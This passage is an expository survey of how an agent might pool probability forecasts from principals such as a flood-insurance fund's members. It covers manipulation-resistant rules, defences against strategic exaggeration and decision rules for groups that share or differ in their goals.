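Requiring external Bayesianity instead of event-by-event pooling does not prevent manipulation either, as Feys (2026) shows in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, using a different definition of manipulation. Feys asks whether the people who fund programs that price trades by formula could vote on the formula, and the same mathematics covers opinion pools. Feys measures how close the pool is to a member's whole forecast by the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities. On that scale the logarithmic pool is an ordinary average, so any member whose weight is between zero and one can move the pool to their own forecast, as Ben did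 above. With three or more outcomes, every continuous, externally Bayesian pool that preserves consensus is therefore manipulable unless it has a dictator.

These theorems concern opportunities to lie, which people don't always take. Dietrich and List point out that a manipulator must know roughly what the others will say, work out a useful lie and be willing to tell it. Lying may also damage a member's reputation, especially if the group has discussed the question first. The agent can make a useful lie harder to work out by collecting sealed reports. But Ben can still tell which way to exaggerate if he knows only that Ana is less worried than he is. Sealed reports also prevent members from correcting one another's mistakes.

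### What happens when everyone exaggerates

In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) work out where two members of a group that has to invest together end up if they adjust their lies to each other. In their example, both members want the group to be richer and disagree only about the probabilities.

Suppose the fund divides its money between two equally priced contracts, one that pays if there is a flood of any size and one that pays if there isn't. Ana and Ben both value the fund's wealth by its logarithm, so doubling it is worth the same however much the fund already has. The best share to put in the flood contract therefore equals the probability of a flood. Ana's probability is 0.10 and Ben's is 0.50, so an agent using the linear pool would put 30% in the flood contract if both were honest.

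Each member wants the average to equal their own probability, so their best report is twice that probability minus the other's report, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. If Ben reports honestly, Ana's formula gives 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, so she reports 0. Ben's best response is then 1.00 − 0 = 1, and Ana's best response to that is still 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing their report alone, and the agent acts on a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.30. By their own beliefs, Ana loses 0.25 in expected utility compared with honest reporting, and Ben gains 0.09.

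Ben has got exactly the result he wanted because his belief is closer to 0.50 than Ana's, though nothing shows that he knows more about rivers. Chambers and colleagues show that with two members the result is always the median of their true beliefs and a fixed "phantom" vote of 0.50. If Ben had believed 0.70, he and Ana would still have reported 1 and 0, and the result would have been 0.50.

For n members there are n − 1 phantoms, at 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to (n − 1)/n. With three members, the phantoms are at 1/3 and 2/3. Cal gives a flood a probability of 0.40, which is the median of the members' three beliefs and the two phantoms. Ana reports 0, Ben reports 1, and Cal has to understate that belief and report 0.20 so that the average is 0.40. The phantoms matter most for rare events. If every member's probability is below 1/n, all the phantoms are above the members' beliefs, so the median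 is the highest belief in the group. For example, a fund of ten people who all put the probability of a disaster below 10% would act on the highest of their ten probabilities.

With more than two outcomes, the equilibrium works like betting at a racetrack. Each member gets an equal sum and bets it on the outcomes they consider the best value at the current odds. Their equilibrium report is how they split their money, and the pooled forecast is the share of all the money bet on each outcome. For the original three outcomes, Ana bets everything on no flood, while Ben bets 20% on a minor flood and 80% on a major one. The pooled forecast is 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, which is again Ben's true forecast.

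Exaggeration can leave everyone worse off. In another example from the paper, one member assigns three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the other assigns them (0, 1/2, 1/2). Honest reports would average to (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). In equilibrium, each member understates the probability of the middle outcome, on which they agree, and the group acts on (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which both like less than the honest average.

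Larger groups can do worse still. *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2008) studies members who have private information and different known biases, such as museum experts who disagree about how much to spend on a Monet. Each wants to shift the average, and in a larger group must exaggerate more to shift it by the same amount. As the group grows, almost everyone gives the highest or lowest report allowed, whatever they privately know, so the average stops reflecting their information. This happens because their biases differ, and members with identical biases would have no reason to misreport.

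In the setting that Chambers and colleagues study, an agent can't design a more elaborate reporting game in which the lies always cancel out and leave the honest linear pool, unless one member is a dictator. They prove that if any game always leads to a rule's answer in equilibrium, the rule must have a property they call recursive invariance, which means that the answer stays the same when members' beliefs move part of the way towards it. Without a dictator, the linear pool lacks this property because moving Ben's belief towards the pool moves the pool as well. The logarithmic pool fails for the same reason.

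The geometric median, which is the forecast with the smallest total straight-line distance to the members' forecasts, passes when the number of members is odd. For Ana, Ben and Cal it gives 0.635, 0.227 and 0.138, so the agent would buy the policy. With three or more members, recursive invariance is also enough for a suitable game to exist, provided the rule returns any forecast shared by all members but one. However, the game in the proof requires each member to report everyone's beliefs along with a whole number, and in some cases the highest number wins. It also assumes that members know one another's beliefs, so a real fund seems unlikely to use it.

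### Medians for a single question

For one yes-or-no question, the agent can get honest reports without any such game by using the median. If the agent asks only about a major flood, and Ana says 0.01, Cal 0.10 and Ben 0.40, the median is 0.10. If Ben says 0.90 instead, the median stays the same. He can change it only by reporting less than 0.10, which moves it further from what he believes. Likewise, Ana can change it only by reporting more than 0.10, which moves it further from what she believes.

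This works if members' preferences are single-peaked, meaning each member most wants the group's probability to equal their own and likes it less the further it moves away in either direction. For a simple purchase, the median is above the break-even probability only if most members' probabilities are, so using it amounts to a majority vote on whether to buy.

Ana and Ben alone have no middle report, so the agent would have to add a phantom. A phantom at 0.02, the river's historical rate, gives a median of 0.02, and the agent declines the policy. A phantom at 0.50 gives a median of 0.40, and the agent buys. Whoever chooses the phantom therefore settles the dispute that the rule is supposed to resolve, and should choose it before seeing any reports. Adding a phantom also means that the rule is no longer externally Bayesian. Shared evidence shifts every member's log odds by the same amount,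 and the median of three people's reports shifts by that amount too, but a median that includes a phantom may not, because the phantom stays fixed.

The protection fails when the agent needs answers to several connected questions. The medians for each outcome in the flood table add up to 0.80, and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes each probability depend on reports about the other outcomes. Medians of ordinary quantities can also be inconsistent. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can always give consistent answers to questions linked in this way while treating members equally, staying neutral between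 rival judgements and resisting manipulation.

If the questions are independent, the group can take the median forecast on each and multiply the medians to get the probability of any combination. Dietrich and List show that this protects the basic questions from manipulation but not the combinations. For example, three members give a wet spring probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and give a rise in premiums 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the group's probability for both events is 0.20, while the first member's is 0.18. By reporting 0.36 for premiums instead of 0.9, the first member can bring the group's figure to 0.18. But the false report also moves the group further from that member's view on premiums, so it makes sense only if the member cares more about the combination.

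### Rules for ordered outcomes

In *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) go beyond a single question to outcomes with a natural order, such as floods ranked from none to major. For each level, they take the median of the members' cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability each member gives to the outcome being no worse than that level. Their condition, level-strategyproofness, requires that no member can move any of the group's cumulative probabilities towards their own by misreporting.

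The middlemost cumulative rule takes the plain median at each level. The proportional cumulative rule first adds equally spaced phantoms, which for three members are at 1/3 and 2/3.

| | No flood | No flood or a minor flood |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cal | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Middlemost cumulative | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Proportional cumulative | 0.60 | 0.667 |

Subtracting each level from the next gives the forecast. The middlemost rule produces 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and its forecasts always add up to one without rescaling. The proportional rule produces 0.60, 0.067 and 0.333. Ben can't raise the probability of a major flood under either rule. He is already the most worried member, so lowering his 0.60 further changes neither median.

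Ben can still influence the middle outcome. He gives a minor flood 0.10, and the middlemost rule gives it 0.30. If he reports 0.80 for no flood and 0.20 for a major one, the two medians become 0.80 and 0.90, and the group's probability of a minor flood falls to his 0.10. But the group's probability of no flood also rises from 0.60 to 0.80, further from his own 0.50, so whether he gains depends on what he cares about.

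Laraki and Varloot therefore have to assume something about members' preferences. Honesty is best for members who want the group's cumulative probabilities to be close to their own, for many ways of adding up the gaps. This assumption suits decisions that depend on whether the river passes some threshold, even if nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter. It doesn't fit members who care about the probability of each outcome separately. With four or more outcomes, only dictatorships keep both kinds of member honest and respect shared certainty.

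When the members' forecasts run in the same order at every level, as they do here, the middlemost rule returns the middle member's forecast. In this case that is Cal's, and the rule ignores how worried Ben is. The proportional rule gives each member a share of the result, but it can rule out an outcome that every member thinks possible. If Cal had given no flood a probability of 0.68 and a minor flood 0.22, both levels would have come out at 0.667, so a minor flood would have had a probability of zero.

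Under either rule, the agent can merge neighbouring outcomes before or after pooling. But the proportional rule is far from externally Bayesian. If the upstream gauge reads high, updating its pooled forecast gives a major flood a probability of 0.645, while pooling the three updated forecasts gives 0.333.

### Practical guards and what they cost

An agent that prefers an averaging pool can limit the damage from lies without making honesty the best policy.

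Clipping means replacing any report below some floor, such as 0.01, with the floor, and treating reports near one in the same way. For a yes-or-no question under the logarithmic pool, a floor of ε keeps a member with weight w from changing the pooled odds by more than a factor of

[(1 − ε)/ε]^(2w).

With a floor of 0.01, that factor is 99 for a member with half the weight and about 2.5 for a member with a tenth of it. Clipping therefore protects a group of ten far better than a group of two. The 0.01 floor would completely undo Ana's lie, but Ben's tailor-made report of 0.017, 0.007 and 0.976 would still bring the pooled probability of a major flood to 0.39. A floor of 0.05 would raise Ana's honest report from 0.01 to 0.05 and the logarithmic pool's probability to 0.159, so the agent would buy the policy even if nobody had lied.

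Clipping distorts forecasts of rare events. If everyone correctly gives a $100,000 loss a probability of 0.0001, insurance against it is worth $10, but a floor of 0.01 makes the agent willing to pay up to $1,000. Clipping does little for a linear pool, where the weights already cap each member's influence. The work of Rausser and colleagues also suggests that members of a large group would report probabilities at the new limits.

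Capping weights gives a firmer guarantee under the linear pool. If no member may move a probability by more than 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.05, so the group needs at least twenty members. But a cap also keeps the agent from making full use of a member who knows more. Suppose Ben's record justifies a weight of 0.80 and his forecast of 0.40 is correct. With that weight, the linear pool gives a major flood a probability of 0.322. A cap of 0.50 lowers it to 0.205 and raises the squared error from 0.006 to 0.038.

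Trimming drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider up to k adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's reports and can work together. Honest members report only whether their evidence points up or down. If errors count in proportion to their size, the best rule is to trim k reports from each end, as long as adversaries are a small enough share of the group. The extra error they cause grows roughly as γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share, so going from 10% to 30% makes it about six times as large. But when Guo and Kong allow a wider range of reports and evidence, even a small group of adversaries can do serious harm. Trimming also discards reports from honest members who have good reason to be extreme.

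Paying members by a proper score gives them a direct reason to be honest. In the wagering scheme of Luo and colleagues, which pays this way, a model's report affects only its own score, so for any wager the honest report earns the most on average. But a forecaster is sure to prefer the honest report only if they care about nothing except the payment, and Ana and Ben also care about what the agent buys.

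The payments may have to be very large to outweigh that interest. Under the logarithmic pool, Ben can get the policy bought by reporting 0.55 instead of 0.40. By his beliefs, this is worth $30,000 to the fund, and half of that is his. The lie lowers his expected three-outcome Brier score by only 0.039, so the agent would have to pay about $390,000 per point to deter him. At that rate, Ana's payment would be about $690,000 lower after a major flood than after no flood, far more than the $100,000 loss the fund wants to insure. If the honest pool were closer to 0.10, a smaller lie would be enough, and the payments would have to be larger.

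When the agent chooses an amount instead of a yes or no, as with the two contracts, scores can reduce exaggeration but not remove it, because a small exaggeration barely lowers a member's expected score but still moves the investment in the direction the member wants. Payments work best for outside forecasters with little stake in the decision, and they require an outcome that arrives in time. Laraki and Varloot developed their rules for cases where the outcome comes too late, such as distant climate change, or where a bad decision could be catastrophic.

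The agent could instead leave out people with strong, visible biases. Rausser and colleagues describe work by Morgan and Stocken in which this makes the remaining members more honest, because in a smaller group an exaggerated report could push the decision further than the person reporting wants. An agent can exclude hired experts this way, but not its principals.

None of these guards helps much if one party can enter many copies of itself, which is easy when the forecasters are AI models. If Ben entered nine identical forecasts against Ana's one, and all ten had equal weight, the probability of a major flood would be 0.361 in the linear pool and 0.305 in the logarithmic pool. The multiplicative pool corrected for the prior would count the copies as nine separate pieces of evidence and make a major flood almost certain. Even the median would equal the copied forecast once the copies outnumbered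 all the other forecasts.

Giving weights to parties instead of forecasts solves this problem. Ben would have a total weight of 0.5 to divide among his forecasts, however many he entered. Identical copies would then have no effect under the linear and logarithmic pools, and Laraki and Varloot build the same requirement into their weighted rules. A fund could also weight parties in proportion to the money they have deposited, since splitting a deposit between two accounts doesn't increase it.

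To weight forecasts by party, the agent has to know who is behind each one. If it can't check identities, it could reduce the weight of forecasts that look alike, but this would also penalise people who agree because they are right, and Ben could evade it by making each copy slightly different. Weighting by party can also reduce accuracy. If Ben hired nine hydrologists who each examined a different stretch of the river, their evidence would count for no more than Ana's single opinion.

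## Acting for members who share a goal

Suppose Ana and Ben want the same thing for the fund and disagree only about the river. They then share a utility function, so once the season was over they would agree on how good the result was. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a similar group: three donors who all want to do the most good per dollar but have different opinions about what each charity will achieve. (The next section covers members who want different things.)

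The agent can build a barrier that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 from a major flood. In units of $10,000, these are the same amounts as in the insurance policy.

| Forecast | Major flood | Expected loss prevented | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.01 | 0.10 | No |
| Ben | 0.40 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Linear pool | 0.205 | 2.05 | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.076 | 0.76 | No |

The choice of pool still decides what the agent does, even though nobody disagrees about the goal.

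### When all the members agree

The ex ante Pareto condition is a minimal requirement for an agent like this. If every member expects option A to be better than option B, the group must rank A above B. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.)

Linear pools always satisfy this condition when members share a utility function. The proof takes two lines:

1. The expected utility of an option under a linear pool is the weighted average of its expected utilities under the members' forecasts.
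2. If A's expected utility is higher than B's for every member, A's weighted average is also higher than B's.

The barrier illustrates the first line: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 4.00 = 2.05.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) proved the converse, that only weighted averages of the members' probabilities satisfy the condition. Mongin assumed that members can always divide an event into smaller ones, but Elkin and Pettigrew prove a version for finite lists of outcomes like the fund's. Each possible forecast for the three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The linear pools of Ana's and Ben's forecasts form the line segment between their two points. If the agent's forecast is not on that segment, a second line can separate the agent's point from both members' points. That second line corresponds to a choice between two options that both members would rank one way and the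 agent the other.

The logarithmic pool's forecast is not a weighted average of Ana's and Ben's. Ana gives a minor flood a probability of 0.09 and Ben gives it 0.10, but the logarithmic pool of their forecasts for the three outcomes gives it 0.114. Suppose the fund owns a ticket that pays 1 if there is a minor flood, and someone offers 0.105 for it. Ana and Ben would both sell. An agent using the logarithmic pool would refuse, because it values the ticket at 0.114. It would even buy more tickets at 0.11, although Ana and Ben would both expect to lose money on every one. An agent using the linear pool would value the ticket at 0.095 and sell.

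The condition doesn't fix the weights, which can even change from one set of forecasts to another as long as the result is always a weighted average. It also doesn't determine whether to build the barrier, because Ana and Ben disagree about that. Under the linear pool, building is the better choice if Ana's weight is below about 0.77. If her weight is higher, the agent can decline and still satisfy the condition.

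On a single yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool also satisfies the condition, because its probability always lies between the lowest and highest reports. For the barrier, it gives the same result as a linear pool in which Ana's weight is 0.83. An agent that will make only this decision can't use Mongin's theorem to choose between the two pools. The theorem matters for an agent that will face many different choices over three or more outcomes.

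Members' agreement can also be a poor guide if they have separate evidence. In Neyman's example of a monster under one of three beds, each expert had checked a different bed, and both gave Bed 3 just under 50%. Both would sell a ticket on Bed 3 for 0.60. But an agent that knows what both saw should keep the ticket, because the monster is almost certainly under Bed 3. The experts would want to keep it too if they shared what they had seen. So before the agent treats agreement as binding, it should check that the members would still agree after sharing their evidence. If Ana and Ben have already compared notes and still say 0.09 and 0.10, the agent has no such reason to refuse to sell the minor-flood ticket.

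Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, points out that combining both values and beliefs linearly makes a group rational only at a single moment, and proposes combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically instead. When members share a utility function, though, the agent can pool their forecasts linearly once and update the result by Bayes' rule. After the high gauge reading, for example, the updated pool was still a weighted average of Ana's and Ben's updated forecasts, with different weights. The agent therefore still satisfies the ex ante Pareto condition after the reading, provided it lets the weights change.

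### Small probabilities and large stakes

The two pools differ most when one member reports a tiny probability and the stakes are large. In Toby Ord's choice between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 500, the experts gave the gamble a 10% and a 0.1% chance of success. If the second expert said one in a billion instead, the linear pool would still give about 5%, making the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds would give about 1 in 95,000, making it worth about 0.005. Even with a prize of 500,000, the gamble would be worth only about 5, so the agent would take the certain 10. The first expert values that larger gamble at 50,000, and Ord thinks the agent should take it however low the second expert's probability is.

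The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar argument. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.01%. If the first expert changed to 3%, the expected loss would triple under the linear pool but rise by only 75% under the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert instead changed to one in a billion, the expected loss would hardly change under the linear pool but would fall by a factor of about 300 under the geometric mean of odds. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the disaster should usually care more about the first change, because most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the first expert is right.

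Defenders of the geometric mean reply that an extreme probability often reflects strong evidence, but the post gives an example where it doesn't. Two experts forecast the exact sequence of 20 coin tosses. One thinks the coin is fair and gives every sequence a probability of about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence 10%. The first expert needs no special knowledge to arrive at such a tiny probability, while the second is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin.

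A reply to the post gives a counterexample to averaging probabilities. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make cheap tickets look like a good investment. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 20 million. With ten equal weights, one person who says 10% keeps the linear pool at 1% or more, whatever the others know. A careless high report can therefore lead the fund to waste money, just as a careless low one can lead it to pass up a good opportunity.

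Another commenter keeps the numbers but changes the question to whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people see a long sequence and guess 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. In this case, the group should follow the tenth person. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can be right in both cases.

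For the fund, a disagreement this large is a reason to ask questions before pooling. The agent should ask whoever gave the tiny number whether that number allows for a mistake in their reasoning. Experts sometimes calculate a risk of one in a trillion from a model and report that as their probability, although the model is far more likely than that to be wrong. The agent should also ask whoever gave the large number what they have seen that the others haven't. If nobody can explain the difference and either expert might be right, the linear pool is the better guide for a bet, because the value of a bet is proportional to the probability of winning it.

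### Pooling whole histories instead of yearly rates

Some quantities an agent cares about are not proportional to a probability. The expected wait for a major flood was one example, and the expected life of an institution is another. Suppose two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging these probabilities gives 5.05% and an expected life of 19.8 years, while averaging the experts' expected lives, 10 and 1,000 years, gives 505 years.

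As with the flood, a fixed average rate ignores what each year of survival reveals about which expert is right. To take this into account, the agent can treat each possible year of failure as a separate outcome and average the two experts' probabilities for every one of them. This pools whole histories:

| Method | Failure in year 1 | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
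| Average rate, 5.05% every year | 5.05% | 60% | 7% | 19.8 years |
| Rate that matches the average life, 0.198% every year | 0.2% | 98% | 91% | 505 years |
| Linear pool of whole histories | 5.05% | 67% | 48% | 505 years |

No single yearly rate can reproduce the last row. The institution's chance of failing in the next year is substantial at first, but it drops to about 2.7% if the institution survives ten years and about 0.15% if it survives 50.

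Averaging the rates can also violate the ex ante Pareto condition. The average rate implies a 52% chance that the institution will fail between years 11 and 50, but the experts put this chance at 34% and 4%. Both experts would therefore sell, for 0.45, a ticket that pays 1 if the institution fails in that period, while an agent using the average rate would refuse. Linear pooling satisfies the condition only if the agent applies it to the probabilities of complete outcomes. Here the agent has averaged conditional probabilities, namely each year's chance of failure given survival so far.

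Pooling whole histories doesn't fix the logarithmic pool, because its forecast still depends on how the outcomes are listed, as it did with the floods. If the agent pools only forecasts of whether the institution will fail next year, the logarithmic pool gives about 1%, which would imply an expected life of about 96 years if the agent used it every year. If the agent pools whole histories, it gives a constant failure rate of about 5.2% a year and an expected life of 19 years.

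The expected life of 505 years depends almost entirely on the second expert's forecast. If that expert had put the risk at 0.01% a year, the expected life would have been about 5,000 years, but the chance of surviving 50 years would have risen only from 48% to 50%. An agent choosing a 30-year investment should therefore use the pooled chance of surviving each of those 30 years, and doesn't need to calculate the expected life.

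### Keeping every member's forecast

The agent could instead keep both forecasts and act only where they agree. It then needs a decision rule that works with a set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two:

- **Maximality.** The agent prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected utility under every forecast in the set. It may choose any option that no other option beats in this way.
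- **Γ-maximin** (gamma-maximin). The agent finds each option's lowest expected utility under any forecast in the set, then chooses the option for which this worst case is best.

Building the barrier costs 1 under either forecast. Not building costs 0.1 under Ana's forecast and 4.0 under Ben's. Neither option is better under both forecasts, so maximality allows either. Under Γ-maximin, the agent builds, because its worst case is −1 if it builds and −4 if it doesn't. If the price of the barrier changed, maximality would require building below 0.1, rule it out above 4.0, and allow either option in between. Under Γ-maximin, the agent would build at any price below 4.0, so in this decision it would always do what Ben wants.

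Both rules satisfy versions of the ex ante Pareto condition when members share a utility function. The agent would sell the minor-flood ticket for 0.105 under either rule, because the ticket is worth at most 0.10 according to every member's forecast.

Maximality can allow an option that the group would not choose under any pool. Suppose a half-barrier costs 0.6 and halves the damage. Ana prefers it to the full barrier, and Ben prefers it to no barrier, so maximality allows it. But at every probability from 0.01 to 0.40, either the full barrier or no barrier is better than the half-barrier. E-admissibility, a rule in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), excludes the half-barrier because an option must be best under at least one probability distribution in the set.

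An agent can follow the experts when they are unanimous and otherwise choose the option with the best worst case. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) study this rule in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*. They draw on earlier work that justifies it partly by a "default to certainty", which means the agent takes a certain option unless everyone agrees that an uncertain one is at least as good.

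For the barrier, the answer depends on what counts as certain. If the agent counts flood losses, building is the certain option, because the fund pays 1 and is safe. If the agent measures gains and losses against doing nothing, doing nothing is the certain option:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, counting flood losses | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Don't build, counting flood losses | −0.1 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
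| Build, compared with doing nothing | −0.9 | +3.0 | −0.9 |
| Don't build, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent using Γ-maximin builds in the first version and does nothing in the second. An agent using a linear pool makes the same choice in both, because subtracting the same flood losses from both options doesn't change the difference between their expected utilities. With Γ-maximin, the agent must therefore evaluate the fund's whole position, including property already at risk, rather than each purchase separately.

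### Caution and paralysis

Elkin and Pettigrew defend caution with an example in which Lisa and Stan buy a used car together. Lisa would pay $6,000 and Stan $9,999, so they compromise and pay $8,000. A friend who appraises cars then tells them the car is worth at most $6,000. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that a group should buy only at a price low enough for every member, and sell only at a price high enough for every member. Under this rule, if a contract pays 1 if a major flood occurs, Ana and Ben would buy it only at 0.01 or less and sell it only at 0.40 or more.

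This rule protects each member from trades they expect to lose money on, but it also keeps the group out of almost every market where its members disagree. If the car had been worth $10,000, Lisa's veto would have made the pair miss a bargain. The rule would also stop the fund from building the barrier, which amounts to buying ten of these contracts at 0.10 each. Refusing to trade is safe only if the fund has nothing at risk already, and a fund beside a river is already exposed to floods.

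Worst-case rules can lead an agent to make worse predictions after it sees new evidence. In an example from *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), an agent knows that an event has a probability of 2/3 and is about to see a signal, but has no idea how the signal relates to the event. Before the agent sees the signal, its best worst-case plan is to ignore it and predict that the event will happen, which is wrong a third of the time. After the agent sees the signal, the event's probability could be anything from zero to one. The same rule then makes the agent choose its prediction by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time, so an agent that foresaw this would prefer not to see the signal.

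Bastianello and colleagues avoid such reversals by adding imaginary experts to the group. Each one combines a real expert's probabilities for the coming news with what other real experts would believe after hearing it. Every expert, real or imaginary, has a veto. Decisions then stay consistent over time, but Bastianello and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group is less likely to agree.

Γ-maximin also does not take into account how many people hold each view. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, note that the range is 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts give an event 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, or nine give it 0.1 and one gives it 0.4. They suggest limiting the weights instead of considering every possible weighting. If no expert's weight may exceed 0.2, for example, the range is 0.34 to 0.40 in the first case and 0.10 to 0.16 in the second. *Unanimity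 and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* supports this approach for experts who share a utility function and judge options by their worst case. If the group's valuation of an option must depend only on the experts' valuations of it, pooling with a set of weights is the only rule that respects unanimity.

The same method can resolve the deadlock over the barrier. Suppose Ana and Ben can't agree on exact weights but accept that each should have a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of a major flood then lies between 0.127 and 0.283. This whole range is above the break-even probability of 0.10, so the agent should build under maximality, Γ-maximin or any linear pool with weights inside those limits. If the barrier cost 2, the break-even probability would be 0.20, and the agent would need either narrower limits or a single set of weights.

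Members may also give ranges instead of single probabilities, and the agent shouldn't pick whichever value in a range suits it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians considering a reform that gives each of them a payoff of 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so it is worth adopting only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.70. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is confident that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but a group that used 0.8 as its only probability would adopt it.

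To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura require that if no member judges one option at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. When members have the same tastes, this means that for every way of picking one value from each member's range, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the values picked. If the agent weights the members equally every time, the good state's probability ranges from 0.40 to 0.55, so the group keeps the status quo.

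## Acting for members who want different things, over time

Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean* or stay at home. Neither knows whether it is a nature documentary or a casino heist, and they hope for different things. Elkin and Pettigrew give these numbers:

| | Probability of nature | Probability of heist | Utility of nature | Utility of heist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
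| Jasper | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | −5 |
| Kamal | 0.25 | 0.75 | −5 | 3 |

Jasper expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, and so does Kamal. Staying at home is worth 0 to each of them, so both want to go. An agent that pools their beliefs with equal weights, linearly or logarithmically, gives each kind of film a probability of 0.50. Going is then worth −1 by Jasper's utilities, Kamal's or any mixture of the two, so the agent keeps them at home even though both would rather go.

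Unequal weights rarely help. With a linear pool, the group goes only if one person has a dominant weight on both beliefs and utilities. If that person's two weights are equal, each must be above about 0.85.

When members share a utility function, a linear pool respects every preference they have in common. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that no pooling rule can do this in general once members differ in both beliefs and utilities. Elkin and Pettigrew report that for two such members, the only combinations of probabilities and utilities that respect all their shared preferences are each member's own, so one of them has to be a dictator. Keeping a set of probabilities instead of pooling them into one doesn't remove the problem.

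To respect every agreement, the group has to rank options by a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities. With equal weights, Jasper's utility for a documentary counts three times as much as Kamal's, because Jasper thinks a documentary is three times as likely, while Kamal's utility for a heist counts three times as much as Jasper's. But a group with a single utility function must mix their tastes in the same proportions whatever the film is. The group can't meet both requirements unless one person's weight is zero.

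### How more detail can reverse the group's choice

The group's choice can also depend on how much detail the agent uses to describe the film. Suppose Jasper would enjoy a funny heist film (utility 4) but hate a violent one (−6), and believes there is a 0.90 probability that a heist film would be violent. Kamal likes both kinds equally (3) and believes there is a 0.90 probability that it would be funny. This fits the original numbers, since Jasper still expects −5 from a heist film and Kamal still expects 3.

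| Description of the film | Jasper expects | Kamal expects | Group expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ocean" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature or heist | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nature, funny heist or violent heist | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the pooled probabilities are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the average utilities are −1, 3.5 and −1.5. The group wants to go, then stay at home, then go again, even though neither member has changed their mind about anything.

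Hild (2001), in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, calls methods that combine utilities and beliefs separately "ex post aggregation". Hild found that under all but some exceptional methods of this kind, the group's preference can reverse when its members analyse the same situation in more detail. The reversals can go on forever if the group's choice between two options also doesn't depend on what else is available. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, likewise describe groups whose preferences may keep oscillating as the analysis becomes more detailed.

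Marginalization consistency doesn't prevent this. The linear pool's probabilities add up correctly in every row, but the agent applies average beliefs to average tastes, a combination no member holds. Whoever writes the list of outcomes can therefore steer the decision even under a linear pool. Ex ante aggregation, which combines the members' own expected utilities, gives 1 in every row and so avoids the reversals.

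### Agreement for opposite reasons

The agent may not need to respect Jasper and Kamal's agreement. Mongin (2017) calls it spurious unanimity, because they share a preference but not the reasons for it, and argues that a group has no duty to preserve such preferences. If Jasper and Kamal settled on any shared probability on the way to the cinema, at least one of them would want to go home. Dietrich gives an example in which all the citizens of a state want to leave a union. Some want an open country and others an isolated one, and each group believes that independence will bring the country it wants.

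Economists have therefore looked for weaker versions of the ex ante Pareto condition. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limited it to options whose results depend only on events to which all members give the same probability. This weaker condition still implies that the group's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utilities, and that the group's probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. An agent that accepts it has a reason to use a linear pool even when its principals want different things.

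Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use a different condition. They don't object to trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that at least one person is mistaken. They therefore count an agreement only if a single set of probabilities would justify the preference for every member. Jasper should go only if the probability of a documentary is above 0.625, and Kamal only if it is below 0.375, so no probability justifies going for both, and their agreement doesn't count. If each person's worse film had a utility of −2 instead of −5, any probability between 0.40 and 0.60 would justify going for both. Their agreement would then count, even though they still disagreed about how likely a documentary was.

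People can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In another of Dietrich's examples, everyone thinks that leaving the European Union harms the British economy. Some believe that the government's advisers said so and are reliable, while others believe that the advisers denied it and are mistaken. Dietrich therefore requires the group to respect agreements only when members give the same probability to every event in the model, including the events behind their conclusions.

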